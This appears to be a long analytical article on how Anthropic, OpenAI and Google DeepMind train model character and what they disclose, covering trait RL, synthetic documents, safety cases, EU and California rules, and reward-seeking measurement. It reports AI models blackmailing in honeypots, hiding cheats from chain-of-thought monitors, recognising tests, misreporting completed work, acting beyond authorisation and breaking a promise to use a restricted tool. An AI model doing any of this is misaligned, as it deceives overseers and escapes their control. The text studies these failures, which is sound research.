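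General ability didn't fall. The trait model scored 4.7 points higher on GPQA and 7.1 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering. A coding gain this large is a little odd, because the change replaced standard training data with conversations about honesty and risk. The model might do better on software tasks because it cheats less, or two training runs may differ by several points anyway. The error bars on the team's main charts cover variation between samples, not between repeated training runs, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

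### How well the traits hold under pressure

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to push the trained model into bad behaviour with an instruction before each conversation to play a careless medical adviser who misleads people or sounds too sure. Averaged over five health and mental-health tests, the baseline's score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait model's fell about half as much, from 0.455 to 0.336. An instruction to be a careful adviser raised both scores by about 0.09, so the trait model had not become harder to steer in general.

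They then fine-tuned the trait model and the comparison model on bad medical advice. The trait model's score on a health benchmark fell almost as much as the comparison model's (0.31 against 0.35), which is unsurprising because the training targeted medical advice. On three broader alignment tests, the trait model's score fell by an average of 0.10 and the comparison model's by 0.36.

This second comparison is weaker than it looks because the other model had no RL, whereas the baseline in the earlier tests had as much RL as the trait model. The researchers say their result also fits the explanation that any long run of RL makes a model's behaviour harder to change. They warn that if RL can entrench a good character, it can entrench a bad one too.

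It is also unclear how far the improvement spreads. The health-only experiment limited the training conversations to health, but beneficial behaviour in those conversations includes honesty, which many of the tests outside health also measure. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a trait carries over from one subject to another, but much weaker evidence that training one trait improves a different one.

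Jagadeesh and colleagues hypothesise that a few underlying tendencies drive many alignment scores. They compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations and found an average rank correlation of 0.107 between pairs of evaluations, which is small but more than chance would produce. A model that does well on one alignment test may do badly on another, and a developer who wants several traits probably has to train for each of them.

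### Tools that the model doesn't need

OpenAI varied what the grader rewarded. Anthropic has also tested changing the context around the user's request while keeping the request and the grader the same. Most of its harmlessness training for Claude 4 used chats that covered many topics, but most of these chats contained only a harmful request or a jailbreak attempt, with a brief system prompt or none.

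Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions to some of these environments and made the system prompts longer and more varied. Some of the prompts described circumstances that would supposedly make it acceptable to help with the harmful request. The tools were never useful for the task, and a human user was always present, so the new environments still looked very different from the blackmail test. They then used several mixtures of old and new environments to train a model built on Claude Sonnet 4's base model.

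Models trained on a mixture that included the new environments improved faster on the honeypot tests. Kutasov and colleagues call the effect "small but significant" where they report the experiment, but say in their introduction that adding the environments substantially reduced misalignment. The first description seems safer, because they report a faster rate of improvement rather than a particular final score.

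The team attributes the improvement to more varied safety training, which fits their theory that the blackmail came from a gap in that training. If tools never appear in safety training, a model can learn that its rules apply only in conversations without tools. Including tool definitions, even unused ones, would be enough to break that association. But the team changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the harder system prompts may account for much of the improvement. Refusing a request is more useful practice when the model's instructions offer an excuse to comply.

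The finding also suggests that safety training a lab sets up once and reuses has limits. Kutasov and colleagues note that the tasks labs use to improve capabilities are growing and changing rapidly, so safety data that once generalised well enough may stop doing so. OpenAI reported a similar problem in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Limited internal use of a model it had trained for very long tasks exposed failures that its existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and worked on the model's alignment over long tasks before restoring limited access.

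### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI added controls during RL training to discourage reward hacking, deception and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. In late September it shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and sometimes pushed ahead without the user's permission. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through further RL, so it apparently believes RL can fix the problem.

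On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. The eventual goal is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The guidelines cover containment, monitoring and alignment, and the alignment part deals with what training rewards.

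The first measure is to avoid rewarding cheats. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends using both AI agents and manual review to clean up training datasets. Mowshowitz's outline of the guidelines also lists analysing previous runs, which can reveal loopholes that reviewers missed.

OpenAI also recommends tuning graders to penalise exploits. How well this works depends on what share of exploits the grader catches. In the earlier invented example, honest attempts pass 20% of the time. If the grader gives −1 to each cheat it catches and 1 to the rest, and it catches a share d of cheats, cheating scores 1 − 2d on average. Honest work then scores better only if d is above 0.4, or above 0.5 on a problem the model can't solve honestly. Even above these thresholds, cheats that the grader can't recognise still get full marks, so training may favour them. This is a reason to close loopholes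 as well as punish their use.

A grader could catch more cheating if it read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. OpenAI recommends against this because grading the reasoning can teach the model to hide things. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a critical forum post, describes an OpenAI experiment in which training rewarded cheating but punished reasoning that openly mentioned it. The model learned to cheat in ways that monitors of its reasoning missed.

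OpenAI has broken this rule by accident, when some graders saw the chain of thought during RL for released models. The company argued that this had no easily measured effect on the rewards, and that its measure of how well the reasoning can be monitored stayed fairly constant. It reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the fault and found no change in that measure, but didn't do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence that the mistake did no important damage, because it rules out a very large effect. Subtler damage would be harder to rule out.

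It isn't obvious how the rule applies to deliberative alignment. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's recommendation concerns automated graders. The supervised stage of deliberative alignment uses no grader during training, but it trains the model's reasoning directly, which raises the same worry.

According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI also recommends that developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further progress. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, including its use as a grader or to write training data.

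These were proposals in September, and OpenAI said it expected them to change. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, the company said it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also said it couldn't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depended heavily on restricting what models can reach during training.

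### Measured traits and written principles

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* contrasts OpenAI's study with Anthropic's use of a constitution. It says OpenAI rewards behaviour that it can measure, while Anthropic wants the model to understand why some behaviour is better. The contrast is useful but slightly oversimplified, because OpenAI's deliberative alignment also teaches written rules, and Anthropic follows its training on documents with RL. Anthropic also used written principles to produce the feedback for RL in Constitutional AI, its 2022 method.

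More precisely, the methods differ in whether the model is trained on the text of the standard. In the beneficial-traits study, the grader had written criteria for each conversation, but the model received only the scores and had to infer from thousands of them what the criteria had in common. A model trained on the text of a constitution or safety specification can apply its principles to cases that no grader has marked.

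A developer who rewards traits can check the method step by step. OpenAI could replace the reward, remove a subject from the data and see how the score changed. But the model learns whatever the grader recognises as the trait, so if the grader mistakes hedging for honesty, RL will teach the model to hedge heavily. Written principles don't depend on a grader in this way, but a model may learn to recite them without following them, as happened in the trading experiments by Baines and colleagues.

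Nobody had compared the two approaches directly when The Decoder wrote about them in June 2026. The published results aren't directly comparable, because the labs trained different models and reported different scores.

A fair test would compare four copies of one base model, trained with synthetic documents, trait RL, both, or neither. All four would get the same total computing and be tested on evaluations that neither lab had tuned its method on. Both labs already run versions of the agentic misalignment scenarios, so they have at least one test in common. The copy with neither would show whether the effects of documents and rewards simply add up or whether each makes the other work better. Kutasov and colleagues believe that teaching principles and demonstrating good behaviour work best together, and Jagadeesh and colleagues describe their method as complementary to deliberative alignment.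 But OpenAI left synthetic documents out of its trait runs, and the RL in Anthropic's experiment rewarded harmlessness rather than a broad set of traits, so neither lab has yet published a test of the full combination.

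## What labs disclose about the models they release

Most of the experiments in the earlier sections used research models that were not offered to customers. Companies write much less about how they shape the models they sell. They report a released model's test scores at length, but often write only a sentence or two about the training meant to produce those scores.

The table lists what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said about each stage. Entries that begin with "Research" describe an experiment, not the training of a released model.

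| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Filters the corpus (system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, 2025) | Improved GPT-6 Astra's alignment through the composition of its pretraining data (safety overview, September 2026) | Filters the corpus (company documents that Rathi and Radford cite) |
| Midtraining | Documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, from Opus 4.5 onwards (*Teaching Claude Why*, May 2026) | Research: documents about AIs facing dilemmas, on a model about the size of o4-mini (March 2026) | Research: documents about Gemini's intended traits, on Gemini 3 Flash (2026) |
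| SFT | Careful answers to difficult questions, in line with the constitution (May 2026) | Examples of reasoning about written safety rules (deliberative alignment, December 2024) | With pretraining, the source of most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits, according to its researchers (2026) |
| RL | A varied set of environments, some with tool definitions added (May 2026) | Improved grading for GPT-6 Astra, and practice against automated attackers (September 2026) | Little effect on those traits in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (2026) |

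Anthropic's most specific statements concern midtraining and SFT. OpenAI's main statement about Astra mentions the beginning and end of training but not the middle. The Google DeepMind entries for SFT and RL come from a study that compared released Gemini models with versions that had only been through SFT, so they are measurements of the company's models, not descriptions of what went into training them.

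Some developers of open models disclose far more. Anyone can download the SFT data of the Allen Institute's Olmo models, which let Google DeepMind researchers swap Gemini's answers for Olmo's. But a published training method may have little to do with character. DeepSeek's account of how it alternated RL and SFT to make R1 is mainly about teaching a model to reason.

### Anthropic's claim about every model since Opus 4.5

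In a list of limitations, Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic applied its techniques to every production model beginning with Claude Opus 4.5 and observed improvements. In their discussion, they add that three findings underlie most of the changes to Claude's safety and alignment training data between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5: demonstrations of good conduct aren't enough, documents can teach the principles before RL begins, and safety data needs variety.

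This shows what kinds of data Anthropic uses and roughly in what order. The experiments show how Anthropic made each kind, down to the list of names Claude should avoid. It's less clear how much of this applies to a particular released model. "These techniques" covers advice chats, documents about the constitution, stories, and RL environments with unused tools, and Kutasov and colleagues don't say whether every model was trained with all of them or in what proportions.

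The amounts matter because the experimental results were so sensitive to them. A large set of documents and positive stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the researchers expected a larger set to cut it further. The statement is consistent with Opus 4.5 having trained on a tenth as much, in which case the documents may have contributed little, or on ten times as much, in which case they may account for most of the effect. Anthropic also hasn't said whether it mixed the documents with ordinary web text when it trained its released models, as Baines and colleagues and Cho and colleagues did in their experiments.

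Kutasov and colleagues quote some training transcripts to illustrate their experimental datasets. For example, they chose the power-grid conversation about approval thresholds to show what the advice set looks like. That conversation doesn't show what share of a released model's training chats were similar.

Readers also can't tell how much of the improvement came from these methods, because the introduction credits "more prosaic improvements" to training data, RL environments and rewards as well, without describing them. To separate the effects, Anthropic would have to train a second copy of Opus 4.5 without the documents, put it through the same SFT and RL, and test both. The second copy could start from the same pretrained model, but Anthropic would need to repeat nearly everything else.

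The closest thing to such a comparison is between released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models in situations unlike its training data, as one would expect if the newer methods generalise better. But the models differ in many other ways, sometimes including size, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

Anthropic probably runs more informative tests internally. Kutasov and colleagues describe what they call a standard process for fixing a behavioural fault. The team guesses at the cause and tests the guess, for example by training with and without a suspect RL environment. It then scores possible remedies on a test unlike the training data and applies the best one to a large run, watching for expected and unexpected effects. They have published the experiments behind the middle steps in some detail, but hardly anything about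 the last step.

Kutasov and colleagues published this claim on 8 May 2026, so "every production model" can't include models that Anthropic released later, such as Fable 5.2. Anthropic has probably carried on in the same way, since the paper describes a standard process, but that is a guess.

### Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and the test

In the same post, Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only production models Anthropic has trained on its synthetic honeypots.

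This may be the more useful of the two statements, because it changes how to read a published number. Given the admission, Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate mostly shows that the training worked on scenarios like those it included, and is weaker evidence about the model's character. Opus 4.5's 0% is better evidence about character because the company had stopped using that data.

This evidence is imperfect, though, because the advice chats cover the same subject as the test in a different format.

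The admission leaves out how many honeypots the two models trained on and whether this happened in SFT or RL. For interpreting a score, those details matter less than knowing that training overlapped with the test. A lab could disclose this for any test and any model in one sentence of a system card.

### OpenAI's sentence about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI wrote on 3 September 2026 that it had made Astra better aligned through changes "spanning the composition of our pre-training data" and the way it grades answers in RL. The rest of that paragraph reports results. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and staying within what users had authorised. It also received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation built from more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex.

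"Composition" could mean that OpenAI removed text about misbehaving AIs, added text about well-behaved ones, or changed the shares of ordinary sources such as code and web forums. In the small models tested in *Alignment Pretraining*, adding good examples worked much better than filtering out discussion of AI. If OpenAI added such examples for Astra, this would be the first sign of the method at the scale of a flagship model, but the sentence has too little detail to tell.

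The part about grading is just as vague. It could refer to a grader that penalises cheating more reliably, or to one that rewards honesty or caution. "Spanning" also suggests changes at the stages in between, but OpenAI names none in the overview. In its March 2026 experiments, documents about AI dilemmas had little effect on agentic behaviour, so the company may have left midtraining out of Astra's recipe. It could equally have written better documents and tried again.

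The system card's chapter on data and training has one sentence about data, in which OpenAI says it trained Astra on diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. In a paragraph on RL, OpenAI says the model learns to think before it answers and that this helps it follow the company's policies. The chapter doesn't mention the composition of the pretraining data or how RL outputs were graded.

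OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published in December 2025 for GPT-5.2, listed three sources of data: the public internet, partnerships with third parties, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. OpenAI left this list out of Astra's card, but included a longer version in the summary it published for EU regulators.

Neither the overview nor the chapter on training gives amounts, samples or the order of the steps. Neither compares Astra with a version trained without the changes. That comparison would be much harder for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because properly testing a change to the pretraining mix means pretraining the model twice, on more than 10 trillion tokens each time. OpenAI could run the comparison on smaller models and publish the results, as Rathi and Radford did for token filtering.

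The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol can't fill the gap, because the two models differ in nearly everything, including ability. A more capable model may stay within its authorised scope because it understands its instructions better. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" and credits "big bets" on pretraining, RL and alignment. The evidence in the safety overview covers only OpenAI's own earlier models, so it doesn't support a ranking against other companies' models.

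### Where the Astra card gives more detail

OpenAI discloses more about some narrower kinds of training. In the card's chapter on robustness, meaning resistance to attacks on the model's safeguards, OpenAI reports that it trained Astra against attacker models, including an automated one called GPT-Red, and then tested it on attacks that such models had written. OpenAI states that half the prompts in each of the fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that it hadn't used to generate training data. It also tested Astra against prompt injection, in which a web page or document contains instructions meant to hijack the model. Astra withstood 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%, so the share of successful attacks fell by a factor of about 18.

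The reader learns what the model was trained on, what it was tested on, and how far the two overlap, and can make sense of the result without seeing the training data. A similar note about the alignment tests would answer many of the questions raised in the overview.

OpenAI moved in that direction on 9 September, six days after publication, when it revised the card's Alignment section. According to the change log, the revision clarifies which tests OpenAI built after training Astra, and how its honeypot evaluation relates to the training and to the Hugging Face incident in July. OpenAI also added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

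On the same day, OpenAI rewrote the section on metagaming. It now stresses that its metagaming measurements cover only what the model writes in its chain of thought. It distinguishes this from "oversight gaming", in which the model also acts on its reasoning about graders or monitors in a way that undermines the result. It also withdrew a chart comparing models. Later in the month, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding that it had misconfigured the test, and updated some of the alignment tests. These corrections are to OpenAI's credit, but they mean that anyone who quotes a score from a system card should give the date they read it.

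The card also links Astra's behaviour towards teenagers to post-training, where OpenAI says it built in new protections for users under 18. It trained the model not to take part in romantic roleplay with them, encourage age-restricted challenges, or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI doesn't separate SFT from RL or say how much data it used, but it does state what it wanted the model to do, unlike in its sentence about pretraining.

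### GPT-6.2 and the model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November for the successors GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The card again has one chapter on data and training and many more on dangerous capabilities, threat models and safeguards, because such cards are meant to show that a release meets the company's own risk thresholds.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at communicating with the user about the work it had done. The explanation doesn't identify the training that caused these faults.

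Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that the GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. This seems similar to the communication problem in GPT-6.1, which OpenAI withheld. But OpenAI was comparing the new models with GPT-6 Astra, so they could still be much better than GPT-6.1. Mowshowitz is pessimistic about the results because he expects tests to become more misleading and alignment to become harder as models improve, in which case a similar score means lost ground.

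### Evidence of alignment without a recipe

Between August and December 2026, OpenAI wrote repeatedly about how to show that a model is aligned. In August it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its largest planned RL run was on hold while it ran smaller training and evaluations, partly to "establish more evidence of alignment". In September it published its guidelines on safety cases.

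By November, OpenAI said that it required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. According to the same post, its main safeguards vary by stage. During research, OpenAI relies on sandboxes (sealed computing environments). It tests alignment and monitors closely when staff start to use the model, and adds protections against misuse and misalignment when the public does.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes evidence from a fixed set of tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, simulations of deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which someone actively looks for ways to make the model misbehave. OpenAI discusses what each can reveal and where it falls short. For the fixed tests, it asks whether a model recognises that it is being tested.

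There is a good case for putting the effort into test results. A training recipe isn't evidence that a model behaves well, since similar recipes have worked well at one lab and poorly at another. Someone deciding whether to trust Astra with their email would find a good test result more useful than a list of its training documents.

But readers can't see how a test result depends on the training. The earlier arithmetic on honeypots showed that a clean score from a model trained on similar scenarios can be almost useless as evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. So to judge the evidence, readers most need to know how much the training overlapped with the tests. Amounts, order and document samples matter more for understanding why the model behaves as it does, or for copying the method.

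Other kinds of evidence are also getting weaker. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. The company stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Still, if a developer can learn less by reading a model's reasoning, it needs better evidence from elsewhere, such as a detailed account of what training rewarded.

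### The EU summary of Astra's training content

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires a company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, following a template from the EU's AI Office. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model's release.

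The template sorts data by source, with headings for public datasets, data from third parties, web crawling, user data, synthetic data and anything else. It has no question about the stage at which the developer used the data, or the behaviour the data was meant to produce. This follows from the summary's purpose, which, according to a recital to the Act, is to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, enforce their rights.

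The form's section on synthetic data comes closest to describing midtraining. OpenAI confirmed that it trained Astra on AI-generated text, images, video and audio, and named GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated the data. Asked about other models, such as a developer's own unreleased ones, OpenAI answered that it used specialised internal and third-party models to fill gaps where training data was scarce. It said that these models "may be used" to generate examples for purposes including coding, reasoning, safety and evaluation.

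The word "safety" in that list is the section's only reference to shaping the model's behaviour. It could mean synthetic articles about well-behaved AIs, chats in which the model refuses to help with a weapon, or something else. "Examples" fits chats better than articles, but one word on a form is weak evidence. OpenAI gives no amounts or samples, and the template has no field for them.

Knowing which models wrote a model's training data can help outsiders explain its behaviour. Google DeepMind's experiments found that a model can inherit traits, such as a readiness to blackmail, from whichever model wrote its SFT answers. An outsider who finds an odd habit in Astra now knows to look for it in GPT-5.5. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI lists a related threat for GPT-6.2, in which a model corrupts later research by generating unsuitable training data.

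Companies report the size of their training data only in very wide bands. For text, the options are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, and OpenAI ticked the last. If Astra had trained on 340 million tokens of documents about good conduct, as much as OpenAI used in its March experiments, they would make up at most 0.0034% of the total. A corpus a hundred times larger would still be under half a per cent, and OpenAI would tick the same box in either case. Companies may also leave dynamic datasets out of the estimate, and the model's own attempts during RL may well count as dynamic datasets.

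The dates of the training data help in interpreting the alignment tests. OpenAI says that its web crawl ran from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, and that it collected some other data as late as 6 August. Anthropic published its blackmail case study in 2025, well inside the crawl period. This doesn't prove that the case study is in Astra's training text, but anyone who runs the blackmail scenario on Astra should allow for the possibility.

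OpenAI also says that the summary applies to GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". If the company counts GPT-6.2 Astra as one of those releases, it could change the model's behaviour a great deal in post-training without updating the public summary.

### What regulators can ask for, and what California requires

The Act requires developers to keep technical documentation of their training methods, their main design choices and what they designed the model to optimise for. They must give it to the AI Office on request, but the public doesn't see it. Under a code of practice that accompanies the Act, companies that sign the safety chapter also send the AI Office a report on their most capable models, with a high-level description of how they trained each model and a specification of how they intend it to behave. A regulator could use these documents to ask OpenAI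 what it changed in Astra's pretraining data, but the answer would not necessarily be made public.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses, summarises their risk assessments and describes any part that outside evaluators played. Developers have to consider bad behaviour, since the risks include a model escaping its developer's control, but the act doesn't require them to explain how they trained a model to behave well or to list the data they used to do so.

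OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices meet both sets of rules. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, as well as reporting, security and incident response. The company says it sets its own standards, including those that go beyond the law, in its older Preparedness Framework. Shaping behaviour in training isn't on the list of topics, though a company could describe it as one of its measures against loss of control.

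A developer can therefore comply with these public duties without disclosing anything about midtraining. Anthropic's post and OpenAI's sentence about pretraining data both disclosed more than the law required. Regulators wrote the rules to address copyright and catastrophic risk, and the rules don't cover how a company gives a model its character.

### Why labs hold back

Labs seldom explain why they have left out a particular detail. OpenAI gave general reasons in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and the safety implications of large models for not describing how it had built the dataset or trained the model. Competition is surely still a reason. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another company's outputs, and a company worried about that has little incentive to publish its training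 documents.

Legislators have accepted some of this. Under the recital behind the EU summary, the summary should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, and should take trade secrets into account. California lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe the kind of material they removed and justify removing it.

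Anthropic's position is a little different, because it wants others to copy the method. Kutasov and colleagues say they are encouraged that other frontier labs will be able to apply similar techniques. They warn that details they haven't documented may matter, which seems more like uncertainty about which details are important than a decision to hide them. They don't explain why they left out the amounts for released models.

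Labs have a safety reason to withhold some of the information they leave out. If a company publishes its honeypot scenarios or the documents it wrote to counter them, these may end up in later models' pretraining data and teach those models to recognise the tests. This is a reason to withhold samples, and perhaps to share them only with people who agree not to post them online, but not to withhold a token count, the order of the stages, or a statement that a particular test resembles the training data.

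According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements in November with four outside assessors who may see some of its training data and records of training interventions, and the company may ask them to redact confidential information from their reports.

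## What outsiders can verify

When a lab says it has improved a model's behaviour through training, it usually claims that the method works, that it used the method on the model it released, and that the model behaves well because of it. Kutasov and colleagues make all three claims for Claude. OpenAI makes the last two in its sentence about GPT-6 Astra, but describes the method too vaguely for anyone to test it.

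Outsiders with an open model and enough computing power can test a training method, but they need the lab's records to confirm that the lab used it on a released model. To show that the method caused the model's good behaviour, someone has to train the model again without it. Outsiders can also test a released model directly, which shows how it behaves but not why.

### Repeating a method on an open model

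Li and colleagues published the code for model spec midtraining and used open models, so Baines and colleagues could check both main experiments. They reproduced the shutdown results on the released models and on models they trained themselves, but the cheese result depended a good deal on the model.

Published data also lets a better-equipped team test a result at a larger scale, as OpenAI did with some of the documents by Tice and colleagues. Readers can't check OpenAI's test, because the company hasn't released the base model it used, but they could repeat the comparison on a large open model.

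A failed replication is harder to interpret, because small choices in the recipe can affect the result. Jose and Stastny generated their documents about reward hacking with a process that Slocum and colleagues published in 2025. As in the original recipe, they put a marker at the start of each document and mixed in an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. Both steps are meant to stop a model from bringing up its new beliefs where they don't belong. Højmark and colleagues used the same process to teach models about graders. They dropped both steps because their models could state the new belief when asked but often didn't use it on a task. So the recipe may partly explain why Jose and Stastny found that a belief was shallow. They also tried other mixtures, which makes their negative result more convincing than a single run would.

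Even a successful replication shows only that the method works on the model the outsider used. In the studies of alignment midtraining on open models described earlier, the largest model had 120 billion parameters, and the post-training was much lighter than a commercial lab's. Google DeepMind's work on Gemini is the best evidence so far that the approach also works on another company's commercial model, but outsiders can't repeat that experiment either.

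### Whether a lab used the method

Outsiders mostly have to rely on what the lab says about its training data. OpenAI writes in Astra's system card that its alignment work covers "the entire training stack", and that it teaches the model its Model Spec through a large and varied set of examples of the principles in real situations. This describes the kind of data OpenAI used, but no one outside the company can confirm it.

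An outsider could look for signs that Claude learned from Anthropic's synthetic documents, for example by asking it detailed questions about its constitution. But Claude might also answer well because it was trained on web pages containing the published constitution and the extensive commentary on it. Good answers therefore wouldn't show whether Claude learned from synthetic documents. Poor answers would be only slightly more informative, because later training can weaken what a model learned from documents.

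### Tracing behaviour to training data

Outsiders can investigate the causes of a model's behaviour if its developer publishes enough. In September 2026, Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, described how the interpretability company Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour in Olmo 3 to individual training examples. Goodfire could use Ai2's preference dataset, Dolci, which contains every preferred and rejected answer. It also had intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the training recipes, and Ai2's standard tests of ability.

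Preference training had made Olmo more capable, but also more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions framed as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the change to Dolci preference pairs in which the preferred answer encouraged the model to comply and the rejected answer discouraged it. The researchers could then alter the data and measure whether the model refused more often without losing its gains in ability.

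An invented example shows how such a fault can go unnoticed. Suppose a dataset has hundreds of thousands of pairs, and in 500 of them one answer complies with a harmful request and the other refuses. If the preferred answer complies in 250 of those 500, the pairs roughly cancel out. If it complies in 300, training pushes the model towards compliance 100 more times than away from it, although nobody decided that the model should comply more. Someone skimming the dataset would be unlikely to notice the imbalance.

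Goodfire's method, which it calls predictive data debugging, also forecasts, before a full training run, which behaviours preference training will strengthen. It found a group of prompts for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Preference training made Olmo more willing to write these stories. A fixed set of tests would probably have missed this change, because developers are unlikely to think of testing for it.

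Ai2 has an interest in advertising what its open models make possible, and Goodfire explained only part of the increase in compliance. The example also concerns only one stage of training and one fault. A lab's claim that its model behaves well because of midtraining would be harder to check, since good behaviour may have several overlapping causes. But an outsider could at least try to test such a claim with Olmo by leaving out some data, repeating the later stages and comparing the results.

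Nobody outside the company can trace a behaviour of Claude or GPT-6 Astra to the training that caused it. That requires the training examples, a copy of the model from before the stage being tested, and the recipe for everything that followed, and customers get only the finished model's answers. Labs do run such investigations themselves, but readers have to take the results on trust. OpenAI traced its models' mentions of goblins to a reward, and Google DeepMind swapped the answers in Gemini's SFT data to find where its blackmail came from.

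Access to training data can make a large difference to an investigator. In an Anthropic study, four teams with different levels of access searched for a model's hidden objective, and the three that could see the training data found it.

### Testing a model that recognises tests

Outsiders can test how a released model behaves, and labs also let some of them test models before release. The results are weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary situations but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in half the runs, it will misbehave in 5% of them, and if it suspects one in 95% of runs, it will misbehave in only 0.5%.

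Discarding every run in which the model mentions a test corrects for test awareness only if the model writes down its suspicions, and it may not. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra and found that it voiced such suspicions in 41.1% of samples, against 27.7% for GPT-5.5, both at a high reasoning setting. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at the maximum setting. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. Apollo had three days to test the model and could read its chain of thought on only two of them.

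### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI published a way to measure whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it predicts will score well. The measurement doesn't depend on the model's statements about being tested.

The simplest test would be to tell the model in its prompt what the grader rewards and see whether it acts on that. This sometimes works. A checkpoint from a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, asked for a random odd number, noticed a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers and answered 4. But more capable models can recognise that they are being tested. When a grader's taste in code conflicted with the users' taste, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and followed the users.

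Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore put the belief into the model through synthetic documents. For questions of coding style, the procedure was:

1. Describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's automated grader prefers one way of writing code, such as a compact "list comprehension", and another party prefers the alternative, an ordinary loop.
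2. Have a language model expand each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, or roughly 10 million tokens.
3. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents in which the two preferences are reversed.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often each uses the compact form.

The measure is R(grader wants it, other party doesn't) − R(other party wants it, grader doesn't), where R is how often the model uses the compact form. A large positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The other party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented EU law.

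The researchers needed the parties' preferences to conflict because a model's belief about what one party wants spreads to others. In an early trial, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that EU law preferred list comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership supported EU law and started using list comprehensions. The documents describe what each party wants but never show a model obeying, so the model couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

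The most important experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish its task without that tool. One set of documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set swapped the two. The table shows how often the model broke its promise at two points in the o3 run, a capability training run that included no safety training.

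| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

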